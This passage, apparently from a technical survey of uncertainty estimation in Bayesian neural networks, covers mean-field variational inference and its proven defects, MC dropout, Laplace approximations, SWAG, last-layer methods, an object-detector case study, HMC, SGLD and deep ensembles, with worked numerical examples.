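The approximation understates the standard deviation by a factor of about three at (1, 1), an input unlike anything in the training data, and overstates it by about 40% at (1, −1), where there are plenty of data. Both errors make the standard deviation less useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs.

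The shrinkage comes from the direction of the divergence. KL(q ‖ posterior) is an average over q, so it penalises q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for putting little where the posterior has some. Minimising the reverse divergence, KL(posterior ‖ q), would give each weight its correct variance of 1, and the sum and the difference would both have variance 2. But this requires averages over the posterior, which variational inference is meant to avoid.

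### Too little uncertainty between clusters

Foong and colleagues proved that networks can have the same defect. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and independent Gaussian weights. It concerns two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it. At any point on the line closer to the origin than both inputs, the output variance cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two inputs. The same holds for a line that crosses a coordinate plane at right angles. If the data lie in two such clusters and the variance is 0.01 at each, it is at most 0.02 halfway between them, however far apart they are. A different prior or a better optimiser can't remove this limit, because the theorem depends only on the family of distributions.

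The result would matter less if the exact posterior behaved the same way. Foong and colleagues checked this with two clusters of points in a plane and a network with 50 hidden units. Their references were Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a Gaussian process. A Bayesian network approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, and the Gaussian process has an exact formula for its posterior. The two references gave nearly the same results and were much less certain between the clusters than near them, whereas the mean-field network was equally confident in both places.

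A second hidden layer removes the theoretical limit. Foong and colleagues showed that such a network with independent weights can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions over a bounded region as closely as desired, if its layers are wide enough. In their construction, one unit computes the desired mean, and another computes the desired standard deviation and feeds the output through a weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

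Training did not reach such solutions. In deeper networks on the same two clusters, the standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. Foong and colleagues then started training from a q that already had the right uncertainty between the clusters, but maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty. They conclude that the objective is at least part of the cause.

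The defect can also ruin the choice of which examples to label. On a data set about ship propulsion with 14 inputs, Foong and colleagues started with five labelled examples and repeatedly added the one with the most uncertain prediction, 50 in all. With the Gaussian process, this gave an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for examples chosen at random. With a mean-field network of one hidden layer, it gave an error of 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choice. Always predicting the average would give about 1. Choosing by this network's uncertainty kept adding points at the edges of the data and missed whole clusters near the centre. With four hidden layers, choosing by uncertainty did about as well as random choice (0.31 compared with 0.32).

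### Wide networks that ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that as the layers grow wider, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior, as if the network had no training data. The exact posterior's predictions still depend on the data in this limit.

The proof compares the best q with the prior, which is itself a member of the mean-field family. The best q must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. Its distance from the prior therefore cannot exceed the improvement in fit, and Coker and colleagues show that this has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the width. A wider network has more weights to move within the same total distance. With one hidden layer of M units and d inputs, the average output obeys

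|E_q[f(x)]| ≤ 2(1 + |x|/√d) · KL(q ‖ prior) / √M

If the distance is 5 nats and |x| = √d, the average output is at most 0.2 for 10,000 units and 0.02 for a million.

The full result requires a fixed data set, Gaussian noise of constant size, and an odd activation function (φ(−a) = −φ(a)), such as tanh. For some other likelihoods, including the logistic one used in two-class classification, Coker and colleagues prove only that the mean and variance of the network's output converge to the prior's. The activation function matters because a tanh unit with random, symmetric incoming weights has an average output of zero, so shifting the network's average output requires moving the weights on both sides of the unit. A ReLU unit has a positive average output that varies with the input, so moving only the last layer's weights may be enough. Coker and colleagues constructed a data set on which a mean-field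 ReLU network about four million units wide still learns.

Coker and colleagues' bounds are too loose for networks of normal size. For convergence, they require the width to grow faster than the number of examples raised to the power L + 1, where L is the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer and 1,000 examples, this suggests a width well beyond a million. In their experiments, the effect appeared at much smaller widths. With two training points at −1 and +1, tanh networks more than 1,000 units wide predicted values within about 0.01 of zero. ReLU networks also fitted every data set worse as they became wider, although it was unclear whether they were converging to the prior.

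### The case for depth

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, defend the mean-field approximation for deep networks. A user needs the right distribution over predictions, and independent weights in several layers can produce the same predictions as correlated weights in one. This is easiest to see in a network without non-linearities, where the layers multiply together into a single matrix. Each entry is a sum of products of weights, and different entries share some of those weights, so the entries become correlated even though the weights are independent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that three layers of weights are enough for every pair of entries to be correlated. They extend this result to networks made of linear pieces, provided the activation function is never flat at zero. This condition excludes ReLU, but they believe the result holds for ReLU in practice.

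Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, a mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate any posterior predictive distribution if the second layer can be as wide as necessary. Their theorem establishes only that a good q exists in a wide network, so it is consistent with Coker and colleagues' theorem that the q with the highest ELBO may be a different one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may have a very low ELBO and that training may not find it.

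They tested whether the weights in real posteriors become closer to independent as depth increases by sampling networks of about 1,000 weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a simple two-class problem. They fitted a Gaussian to one mode of the posterior, then found the best independent Gaussian by the same rule that gave 0.19 above. The information lost by assuming independence was large with one hidden layer and fell quickly as they added more. This evidence is direct, but it covers only one mode at a time, and every sampling run started from a mean-field solution, which may have favoured modes where assuming independence loses little information. The deepest ReLU networks also classified poorly, with 75% accuracy at ten hidden layers compared with over 99% at two, so samples from them are less reliable.

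For large networks, Farquhar and colleagues compared published ImageNet results for SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during training. Accuracy was the same or slightly higher when the Gaussian ignored correlations between weights. They describe calibration as marginally worse, but the expected calibration error more than doubled, from 0.020 to 0.046 in one network and from 0.028 to 0.057 in another. This matters more to someone who relies on the probabilities than to someone who needs only the predicted class.

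Farquhar and colleagues have a stronger argument about where the theorem on clusters applies. With many inputs, the bound for a general point between the data involves every corner of a surrounding box. With ten inputs the box has 1,024 corners, so the bound allows the variance in the middle to be about a thousand times the average at the corners. The theorem also applies to a classifier's raw scores, not to how often its chosen class would change. They conclude that mean-field inference suits large classification problems, but agree that it does not do well on small regression tasks. The evidence against it is strongest for those small tasks, where researchers can compute a reference posterior. Large classifiers have no such reference, so good test scores don't show that the approximation resembles the posterior.

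### Dropout as variational inference

Dropout is a common way to reduce overfitting. During training, it switches off each unit with a fixed probability, using a new random mask for every example. Engineers normally turn it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and treating the variation in the outputs as uncertainty about the weights, a method known as Monte Carlo (MC) dropout (*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, 2015).

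Their justification uses a different family for q. A random weight table W is a fixed table M with some of its columns set to zero:

W = M · diag(z), where each entry of z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

Training adjusts M, and the masks z supply all the randomness. The fit term of the ELBO is an average over masks, which one random mask per example estimates without bias. This is the ordinary dropout loss. Gal and Ghahramani approximate the distance from the prior by a sum of squared weights, which is weight decay. Matching the constants gives

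λ = p l² / (2Nτ)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, N the number of examples, l a constant that sets the width of the prior, and τ the precision of the noise (one divided by its variance). A network trained in the usual way with dropout and weight decay has therefore already maximised an approximate ELBO. Gal and Ghahramani derive this for a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes that the network approximates.

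Dropout is only approximately equivalent to variational inference. Any approximate posterior q that gives a weight a positive probability of being exactly zero has infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior, so the derivation relies on an approximation at that point. For this reason, Foong and colleagues note that the dropout objective is not strictly an ELBO.

Prediction needs no new training:

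1. Leave dropout on and run the input through the network T times, with new masks each time.
2. For a classifier, average the T lists of class probabilities. The entropy split from the previous section applies to them directly.
3. For a numerical output, average the T outputs, and add 1/τ to their variance to account for noise in the data.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the benefit with about 200 carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training period, a standard dropout network confidently predicted an absurd value. With MC dropout, the same network's prediction was still absurd but had a wide error bar.

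MC dropout shares some of the mean-field approximation's defects. Foong and colleagues proved that, for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input. The variance between two points therefore never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points, which again rules out extra uncertainty in a gap. Two hidden layers remove this restriction in principle. But if dropout also applies to the inputs, adding layers does not help in general, and they give a case where the variance cannot be small at both of two inputs whose predictions are very different. In the ship-propulsion test, choosing examples by dropout uncertainty raised the error from 0.22 to 0.69 with one hidden layer and lowered it from 0.43 to 0.38 with three. The three-layer dropout network was the only setting in which either approximation clearly beat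 random choice.

### Does the spread shrink as data accumulate?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows. According to Foong and colleagues, Osband and colleagues argued in 2018 that MC dropout does not guarantee this. If the weight decay is fixed, duplicating every training example leaves the average loss unchanged. Training then gives the same weights, and the same dropout masks give the same spread of predictions, whereas the exact posterior would narrow. In linear models, the spread may not fall even when the added examples are new.

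A small calculation shows that dropout's uncertainty estimate can fail to shrink as data are added. Suppose a model estimates a constant whose true value is 1 from labels whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. Its output is the sum of 100 equal weights, each attached to a unit that always outputs 1, and dropout switches off each unit with probability 0.1. Training without weight decay gives weights that sum to about 1.11, and the outputs under random masks have a standard deviation of 0.033, whether there are a hundred examples or a million. With a flat prior, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 for a hundred examples and 0.001 for a million. Dropout's standard deviation is therefore about three times too small for the small data set and 33 times too large for the large one.

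The formula for λ partly answers this objection. It requires the weight decay to weaken as N grows, so fixing both the decay and the dropout rate, as the objection assumes, departs from the theory. But the calculation above has no weight decay, which is the limit the formula approaches, and the spread still doesn't shrink, so the dropout rate has to change as well.

The derivation allows the dropout rate to be learned, since Gal and Ghahramani list the probabilities p among the quantities that define q. In practice, this is difficult because a mask of zeros and ones has no slope with respect to the rate. Concrete Dropout, which Gal, Hron and Kendall proposed in 2017, replaces the mask with a smooth approximation so that gradient descent can adjust the rate along with the weights. In the example, random masks add a fixed amount to the expected squared error of each training point, so the total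 added error grows in proportion to N, while the part of the objective that favours random masks does not grow. As N increases, the best dropout rate therefore falls towards zero, and the spread falls with it.

Learning the dropout rate therefore answers the objection as stated, but it doesn't ensure that the spread shrinks at the correct speed. A layer usually has a single rate, which applies both to inputs the training data cover well and to inputs they barely cover. Researchers can instead choose the rate using held-out data, as some cosmologists have done to obtain intervals with the right coverage, but this corrects the average interval width only for inputs like the held-out ones.

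## How can a distribution be fitted around a single trained network?

The Laplace approximation fits a distribution around the weights of a network that has finished ordinary training, whereas Bayes by Backprop replaces the usual training procedure and MC dropout needs a network trained with dropout. The Laplace method measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. It assigns a small variance to weights that the data determine closely and a larger one to those that can move without harming the fit. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) uses the method on a classifier of electrical disturbances because it needs only one extra pass over the training data and no retraining.

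### The Laplace approximation

Let L(w) be the training loss including weight decay, which equals the negative log-posterior up to a constant, and let ŵ be the MAP estimate. Near ŵ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the loss at ŵ. The expansion has no first-order term because the slope is zero at a minimum. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so

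p(w | D) ≈ N(ŵ, H⁻¹)

The inverse of the curvature is the covariance.

The Laplace approximation can be close to the exact posterior, as in the one-weight classifier with a standard Gaussian prior and two examples (both x = 1, label 1). The loss, w²/2 + 2 ln(1 + exp(−w)), has its minimum at ŵ = 0.67, where the curvature is 1.45. The Laplace approximation therefore has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.83, compared with 0.70 and 0.85 for the exact posterior. The expansion also gives an estimate of 0.291 for the evidence p(D), whose exact value is 0.293. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, point out that engineers can use this estimate to choose the variance of the prior without validation data, which most other approximations don't allow.

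A downloaded network's weights may not minimize any loss the engineer can specify. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) calls it common to use the pretrained weights in place of the MAP estimate anyway. The first-order term is then not exactly zero, but the method omits it.

### Shrinking the covariance

A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, which would take up about 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would be even harder than storing it. The true Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions if training stopped short of a minimum, which would imply meaningless negative variances.

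The Gauss–Newton matrix solves the second problem. It approximates the curvature as

H ≈ I/γ² + Σₙ Jₙᵀ Λₙ Jₙ

where γ² is the variance of the prior, Jₙ holds the slopes of the network's outputs for example n with respect to every weight, and Λₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The approximation drops the second derivatives of the network itself, and what remains is never negative. For a two-class classifier that gives label 1 the probability p, Λₙ is p(1 − p). An example classified with 99% confidence therefore counts about 25 times less than one at 50%, for the same slopes.

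The Gauss–Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so it needs further simplification. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the options are:

| Version | What it keeps | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The curvature for every pair of weights | 10¹² |
| Kronecker-factored (KFAC) | One table for the inputs and one for the outputs | 2 × 10⁶ |
| Diagonal | The curvature for each weight alone | 10⁶ |

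KFAC approximates the curvature for a pair of weights as the product of two numbers. One describes how the two weights' inputs vary together, and the other describes how the slopes at their outputs vary together. KFAC ignores correlations between layers. The diagonal version ignores all correlations, so in the two-weight example of the previous section it would shrink the variances exactly as the mean-field approximation did.

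Another option is to treat only the last layer as uncertain and leave the rest fixed. A last layer with 512 inputs and ten classes has 5,120 weights, and their full covariance fits in about 100 megabytes. When Daxberger and colleagues compared the variants on small image data sets, the diagonal version did significantly worse than KFAC. Applying the method to only the last layer of a trained network usually worked better than applying it to all layers, and took much less computation. They recommend KFAC on the last layer as the default. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models via Stochastic Variational Subspace* (2025) describes a KFAC-based version for the small adapters used to fine-tune language models.

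### Why predictions use a linearised network

Weights drawn from the Gaussian often give networks that fit even the training data badly. This is a problem for the obvious way to predict, which is to run the network with each draw and average the outputs. A network with output w₁w₂x shows why. Suppose both weights have standard Gaussian priors, and a large data set requires their product to be almost exactly 1. One MAP estimate is then w₁ = w₂ = 1.

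Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same small amount hardly changes the product, so the data contribute no curvature to the Gauss–Newton matrix in that direction, and the Gaussian keeps the prior's variance of 1 there. But at a distance u in that direction, the product is 1 − u²/2, so the sampled networks have an average product of about 0.5, and almost all of them are inconsistent with the data.

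The remedy is to replace the network with its tangent at the trained weights:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

In the example, the tangent stays at 1 however far the weights move in that direction. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) reports the argument that, because the Gauss–Newton matrix implicitly treats the network as linear in its weights, the prediction should too. The output then has a Gaussian distribution with mean f(x; ŵ), the original network's output, and covariance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the weights. If only the last layer's weights are uncertain, the output is linear in them and the tangent is exact.

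Some dependence on how the weights are arranged remains after linearising. The small network computes the same function at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = ½ as at w₁ = w₂ = 1. But after a single observation at x = 1 with noise variance 1, the linearised method gives its output a variance of 0.81 at the first setting and 0.67 at the second. Only the second setting can be a MAP estimate under this prior, so the difference matters most when pretrained weights are used in place of a MAP estimate.

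### How logit variance softens confidence

In a two-class network, the output before the logistic function is a single number, the logit. Averaging the logistic function over a Gaussian logit with mean m and variance s² has no exact formula. Replacing the logistic curve with a cumulative Gaussian curve of the same slope at zero gives a good approximation:

p(label 1) ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) )

where σ is again the logistic function. A logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 when the variance is zero, 0.97 when it is 1, 0.87 when it is 9 and 0.65 when it is 100. This is the "moderated" output that MacKay proposed in 1992.

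The denominator is always positive, so the softened logit keeps its sign and the classifier's decisions don't change. With three or more classes, the usual extension divides each logit by its own factor, so the predicted class can change if the highest logit is much more uncertain than the second highest.

### Confidence far from the data

As the first section described, scaling up an input can push a ReLU network's confidence arbitrarily close to certainty. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a Gaussian over the weights limits this confidence. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Multiplying an input by a growing factor δ eventually takes it into a region that it never leaves, where the logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to δ.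 Their growth cancels in the softened logit, which therefore levels off. If the logit is 4δ and its standard deviation is 3δ, the confidence is 0.867 at δ = 1 and 0.893 at δ = 10, and it never exceeds 0.894.

Uncertainty in the last layer alone is enough. The limiting confidence is then at most

σ( |μ| / (√(π/8) s_min) )

where |μ| is the length of the last layer's mean weight vector and s_min is the smallest standard deviation of the Gaussian in any direction. If both equal 5, the bound is 0.83. If s_min is 0.1, the bound is so close to 1 that it guarantees nothing useful.

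The theorem assumes two classes, ReLU or similar units, and the softened-logit formula. The version for all layers also assumes a linearised network. The Gaussian doesn't have to come from a Laplace approximation, or even resemble the posterior. The theorem concerns inputs scaled without limit, so it is of little use for an unfamiliar photograph whose pixels lie in the normal range.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested last-layer Laplace on pairs of easily confused classes, using images of random noise scaled by 100 as unfamiliar inputs. For classifiers trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, mean confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The noise test favoured the method because they had chosen the prior variance partly by how uncertain it made the classifier on random noise.

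With all ten classes and noise scaled by 2,000, last-layer Laplace separated noise from CIFAR-10 test images perfectly. On MNIST, however, under the same conditions, it was 99.9% confident on the noise and had an AUROC of 0.096, far worse than chance. KFAC over all layers had 55.6% confidence on the MNIST task and an AUROC of 0.973. The gains were small for real but unfamiliar images. A CIFAR-10 network's AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers rose from 0.958 to 0.964.

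In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same researchers bring the limit down to complete uncertainty by adding a Gaussian process whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of δ. The standard deviation then grows faster than the logit, so the softened logit falls to zero. The addition needs no retraining and leaves the network's mean output unchanged.

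### SWAG

The Laplace approximation infers the width of the posterior from the curvature at one point. SWAG estimates it from the weights that training visits. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Start from a trained network and continue gradient descent on small batches, with a constant and fairly large step size.
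2. Save the weights at regular intervals, and use their average as the mean of a Gaussian.
3. Compute the variance of each weight over the saved copies, which gives a diagonal table Σ_diag.
4. Record how the last K copies differ from the running average, as the columns of a table D.
5. Use ½(Σ_diag + DDᵀ/(K − 1)) as the covariance.

The ImageNet experiments started from published networks and trained them for ten more passes through the data. Each prediction averages the outputs of 30 networks drawn from the Gaussian. In networks with batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's output, every draw also needs new averages computed from training data. Daxberger and colleagues found that predicting with 30 draws took more than ten times as much computation as predicting with a single network.

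For a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, SWAG had a negative log-likelihood of 0.660 (lower is better). Averaging three separately trained networks gave 0.692, and averaging five gave 0.648. An ensemble of three SWAG fits gave 0.618.

SWAG's link to Bayes' rule is weaker than these scores suggest. Its motivation was a theory that treats points along the path of gradient descent as samples from the posterior, but Maddox and colleagues found that the theory's assumptions do not hold for deep networks. They did find that the low-loss region was wide in the directions where SWAG's variance was large. But the path covers only a few directions in a space with millions of dimensions, so they expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in a random direction.

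### Last layers designed for uncertainty

Two other methods build the uncertainty into the output layer during training. Variational Bayesian last layers (VBLL) apply variational inference only to the final layer. Let φₙ be the features that the rest of the network computes for example n, and let the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution q with mean w̄ and covariance S. For a numerical target with noise variance τ², the objective in *Flexible Bayesian Last Layer Models Using Implicit Priors and Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2024) amounts to

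Σₙ [ ln N(yₙ | w̄ᵀφₙ, τ²) − φₙᵀSφₙ / (2τ²) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The second term is how much uncertainty in the weights is expected to worsen the fit. Bayes by Backprop estimates this by drawing random weights. Here the output is linear in the weights, so the formula is exact and the slopes contain no noise from sampling weights. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) reports that the computation grows only with the square of the layer's width. For classification, the library *probly* (2026) draws 100 sets of logits from the resulting Gaussian and applies softmax to each. This takes little computation because the rest of the network runs only once.

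The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) makes uncertainty depend on distance from the training data. It replaces the network's output layer with a Gaussian process, in which a training example's influence fades with distance in feature space (*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, 2020). With a prior variance of 1, one noise-free training example and suitable units of distance, the variance at distance d from that example is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1, and close to 1 far away. The mean logit also approaches zero with distance, so the predicted probability approaches 0.5 rather than a limit like 0.894.

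An exact Gaussian process would be too slow for large data sets, so SNGP approximates it with a layer of fixed random cosine features followed by trainable weights. It fits a Laplace approximation to those weights. It also limits how much each hidden layer can stretch its input. In a residual network, where each block adds a correction to its input, this limit prevents very different inputs from ending up with the same features.

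| Method | Training needed | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | None | One pass and a variance calculation |
| SWAG | Extra passes from a trained network | About 30 networks |
| VBLL | A new last layer, usually trained with the network | One pass |
| SNGP | The whole network, with modified layers | One pass |

### One mode and fixed features

All four methods describe only the region around one solution, so they miss any disagreement between modes. Daxberger and colleagues argue that this may be less limiting in practice, and their results partly support this. When CIFAR-10 networks were used to detect images from other data sets, default Laplace had an AUROC of 0.922, above the 0.906 of a sampler that can visit several modes. But an ensemble of separately trained networks scored highest, at 0.940, and the plain network scored 0.921. Laplace lowered the mean confidence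 on the unfamiliar images from 76% to 69% but hardly improved their separation from CIFAR-10 images.

Last-layer methods can also miss unusual inputs, because their variance depends on the input only through its features. Suppose a classifier of pedestrians and cyclists has learned features that respond to wheels and upright bodies. If a person in a wheelchair produces the same features as a cyclist, the last layer gives both the same prediction and the same variance, no matter how rare wheelchairs were in the training data. SNGP addresses this problem by restricting the hidden layers, whereas last-layer Laplace and VBLL use whatever features training produced. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026), which proposes an alternative layer, adds that a VBLL classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the features, and that it estimates uncertainty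 poorly where data are sparse.

### A test on an object detector

Developers may be unable to change a driving system's detector after tuning it for safety, so a method that needs no retraining is attractive. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, applied the Laplace approximation to CenterPoint, a detector that finds objects in laser scans, using the nuScenes driving data. CenterPoint describes each object by a box with nine numbers for its position, size, heading and velocity. They fitted KFAC to the final layers that produce these boxes.

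The linearised prediction needs a backward pass through the network for every output number, which comes to about 876 passes for an average of 97 boxes per scan. Zhang and colleagues replaced these with ten forward passes. For each one, they shift the weights by a random draw from the Gaussian multiplied by ε = 10⁻⁷, then divide the resulting change in the output by ε. The spread of the ten results estimates the same output covariance that the backward passes are used to compute.

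They called a box inaccurate if its overlap with the true box was below 0.4, and uncertain if its uncertainty was above the average. The last column below is calculated from the other scores they report.

| Method | Time | Inaccurate boxes called uncertain | All boxes called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 525 ms | 9% | about 6% |
| Linearised Laplace | 10,636 ms | 14% | about 31% |
| Ten-pass approximation | 542 ms | 40% | about 36% |

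The new method is about 20 times faster than the one it approximates, but it still takes 542 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7.5 metres. It catches 40% of the inaccurate boxes, up from 14%, but it calls 36% of all boxes uncertain. Choosing that many at random would catch about 36% of the inaccurate ones, so the method barely beats chance at this threshold, and linearised Laplace does worse than chance.

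The gap between the two Laplace rows is also suspicious, since a good approximation should score about the same as the method it approximates. The result depends heavily on ε. The share of inaccurate boxes called uncertain is 1% at ε = 10⁻³ and 40% at 10⁻⁷. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more accurate slope estimate. Rounding error could also explain it, because single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits.

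Extending the covariance from the final layers to the whole detector gave a better balance. By the same calculation, the method then flagged about 25% of boxes as uncertain, including 33% of the inaccurate ones. This result would be expected if some of the missing uncertainty lay in the learned features, though the doubt about ε applies here too. The stored matrices grew from 173 to 651 megabytes, while the detector itself takes up 35 megabytes.

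## How do sampling methods and ensembles find several different solutions?

A sampling method draws complete weight settings from the posterior and averages their predictions, without assuming that the posterior is Gaussian or has any other simple shape. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starts and averages their predictions. Both can include solutions that fit the training data about equally well but disagree on new inputs. A distribution fitted around a single network misses these other solutions.

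### Sampling with a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a sequence of random moves in which each move depends only on the current position. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) uses moves that make the chain visit each weight setting, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest version, the Metropolis rule, proposes a random move and always accepts it if the new setting is more probable. If the new setting is less probable, the rule accepts the move with a probability equal to the new setting's posterior probability divided by the current setting's. The evidence p(D) cancels from this ratio, so the method works without computing it.

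Suppose the chain is sampling weights for the three-weight classifier from the first section, and proposes a move from w = 3 to w = 1. The likelihoods are 0.907 and 0.534 and the priors are equal, so it accepts with probability 0.534 / 0.907 ≈ 0.59. It always accepts the reverse move. The posterior probabilities of the two weights are 0.536 and 0.316. Since 0.536 × 0.59 ≈ 0.316, once the chain visits the weights in these proportions, it moves from 3 to 1 as often as from 1 to 3.

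In a network with millions of weights, almost every random change makes the fit worse, so a chain that proposes random changes must either take tiny steps or reject nearly every proposal. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the slope of the loss to propose distant moves that the chain is still likely to accept.

### One iteration of HMC

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over a surface whose height is the loss L(w). As before, L(w) includes weight decay and equals the negative log-posterior up to a constant. One iteration runs as follows:

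1. Draw a random momentum v, with one standard Gaussian number for each weight.
2. Simulate the particle's motion in many small steps of size η. Each step updates v ← v − (η/2)∇L(w), then w ← w + ηv, then v ← v − (η/2)∇L(w) at the new position.
3. Compute the energy E = L(w) + |v|²/2 at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(E_start − E_end)). Otherwise, keep the old weights and count them again.

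Exact motion would conserve energy, and HMC would accept every proposal. The finite steps introduce an error, which the accept-or-reject step corrects.

The one-weight classifier with a standard Gaussian prior and two training examples shows the effect of the step size. From w = 0 with momentum 1, three steps of 0.5 take the particle to w = 1.70. The energy rises from 1.89 to 1.92, so HMC accepts the move with probability 96%. A single step of 1.5 simulates the same length of time with less computation, but it ends at w = 2.63. The energy there is 3.59, so the acceptance probability falls to 18%.

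Every step needs the gradient over the whole training set, which makes HMC extremely compute-intensive for large networks. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) recommend simulating for a time of πs/2, where s is the standard deviation of the prior. For a Gaussian with that standard deviation, this makes the end position independent of the start. If s is 0.1 and the step size is 10⁻⁵, one iteration takes about 15,700 steps, each with a full pass through the data. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on 512 specialised processors as a reference for research, and do not propose it for practical use.

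### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Gillis and Trappenberg credit to Welling and Teh (2011), replaces the full gradient with an estimate from a small batch. Its update is

w ← w − (η/2) ĝ(w) + √η ξ

where ĝ(w) is the estimate of ∇L(w), and ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each weight. To form ĝ, SGLD multiplies the batch's contribution by N/B, where N is the number of training examples and B the batch size, and adds the slope of the weight decay. Without the last term, the update would be ordinary gradient descent. The added noise stops the weights from settling at a minimum, and its size is such that a chain with very small steps would sample from the posterior.

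With steps of practical size, SGLD's samples are biased because it has no accept-or-reject step to correct the errors of finite steps, and because the random choice of batch adds noise that the formula doesn't account for. The usual accept-or-reject step would require the loss on the full training set, which would cancel most of the computation saved by using batches.

A calculation for a single unknown number shows how large each bias can be. Suppose we have 1,000 noisy measurements, a flat prior and a posterior variance of exactly 1. SGLD's samples have a variance of 1.03 if the step size is 0.1 and every step uses all the data. If each step uses a random batch of ten instead, the variance rises to 3.59. Reducing the step size to 0.001 with the same batch size brings the variance back to 1.03, but the chain then takes about 100 times as many steps before its samples stop depending on where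 it started.

### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a method that needs almost no change to ordinary training:

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as the negative log-likelihood.
2. Start several networks from different random weights. The suggested number is five.
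3. Train each network on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Average the networks' class probabilities, giving each network equal weight.

The recipe can also include training on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. Many older ensembles trained each member on its own random resample of the data. A resample as large as the original contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse and that random starts and shuffling provided enough variety.

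For a numerical target, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². The ensemble's mean is the average of the μ values, and its variance is the average of the σ² values plus the variance of the μ values. If two networks predict means of 2 and 4, each with variance 1, the ensemble predicts a mean of 3 with variance 2, half from the networks' estimate of the noise and half from their disagreement.

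### Why separately trained networks disagree usefully

Averaging an ensemble's predictions reduces error most when its members make different mistakes. If five predictors each have an error variance of 1 and the correlation between any two predictors' errors is 0.9, their average has an error variance of 0.92. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 0.60.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) tested whether training networks separately produces more varied solutions than sampling around one trained network. The researchers sampled in four ways: moving the weights in random directions, applying dropout, drawing the weights from a Gaussian that keeps them independent, and drawing them from a Gaussian in which they are correlated along a few directions. They measured how often each sampled network chose a different class from the original network.

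A sampled network can also disagree with the original more often just because it is less accurate, so the diversity score is the rate of disagreement divided by the sampled network's error rate. If two networks each disagree with the original on 8% of images, and their accuracies are 90% and 80%, their diversity scores are 0.8 and 0.4.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, separately trained networks had a better combination of accuracy and diversity than any of the local samples. The gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks. Local samples could be far apart in their weights and still make similar predictions, so distance between weights is poor evidence of diversity.

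These different solutions are connected. The loss rises sharply along a straight line between two trained networks, but Fort and colleagues cite studies that found curved paths of low loss between every pair tested. The predictions change considerably along these paths. A Gaussian centred on one network covers only the part of the low-loss region near that network.

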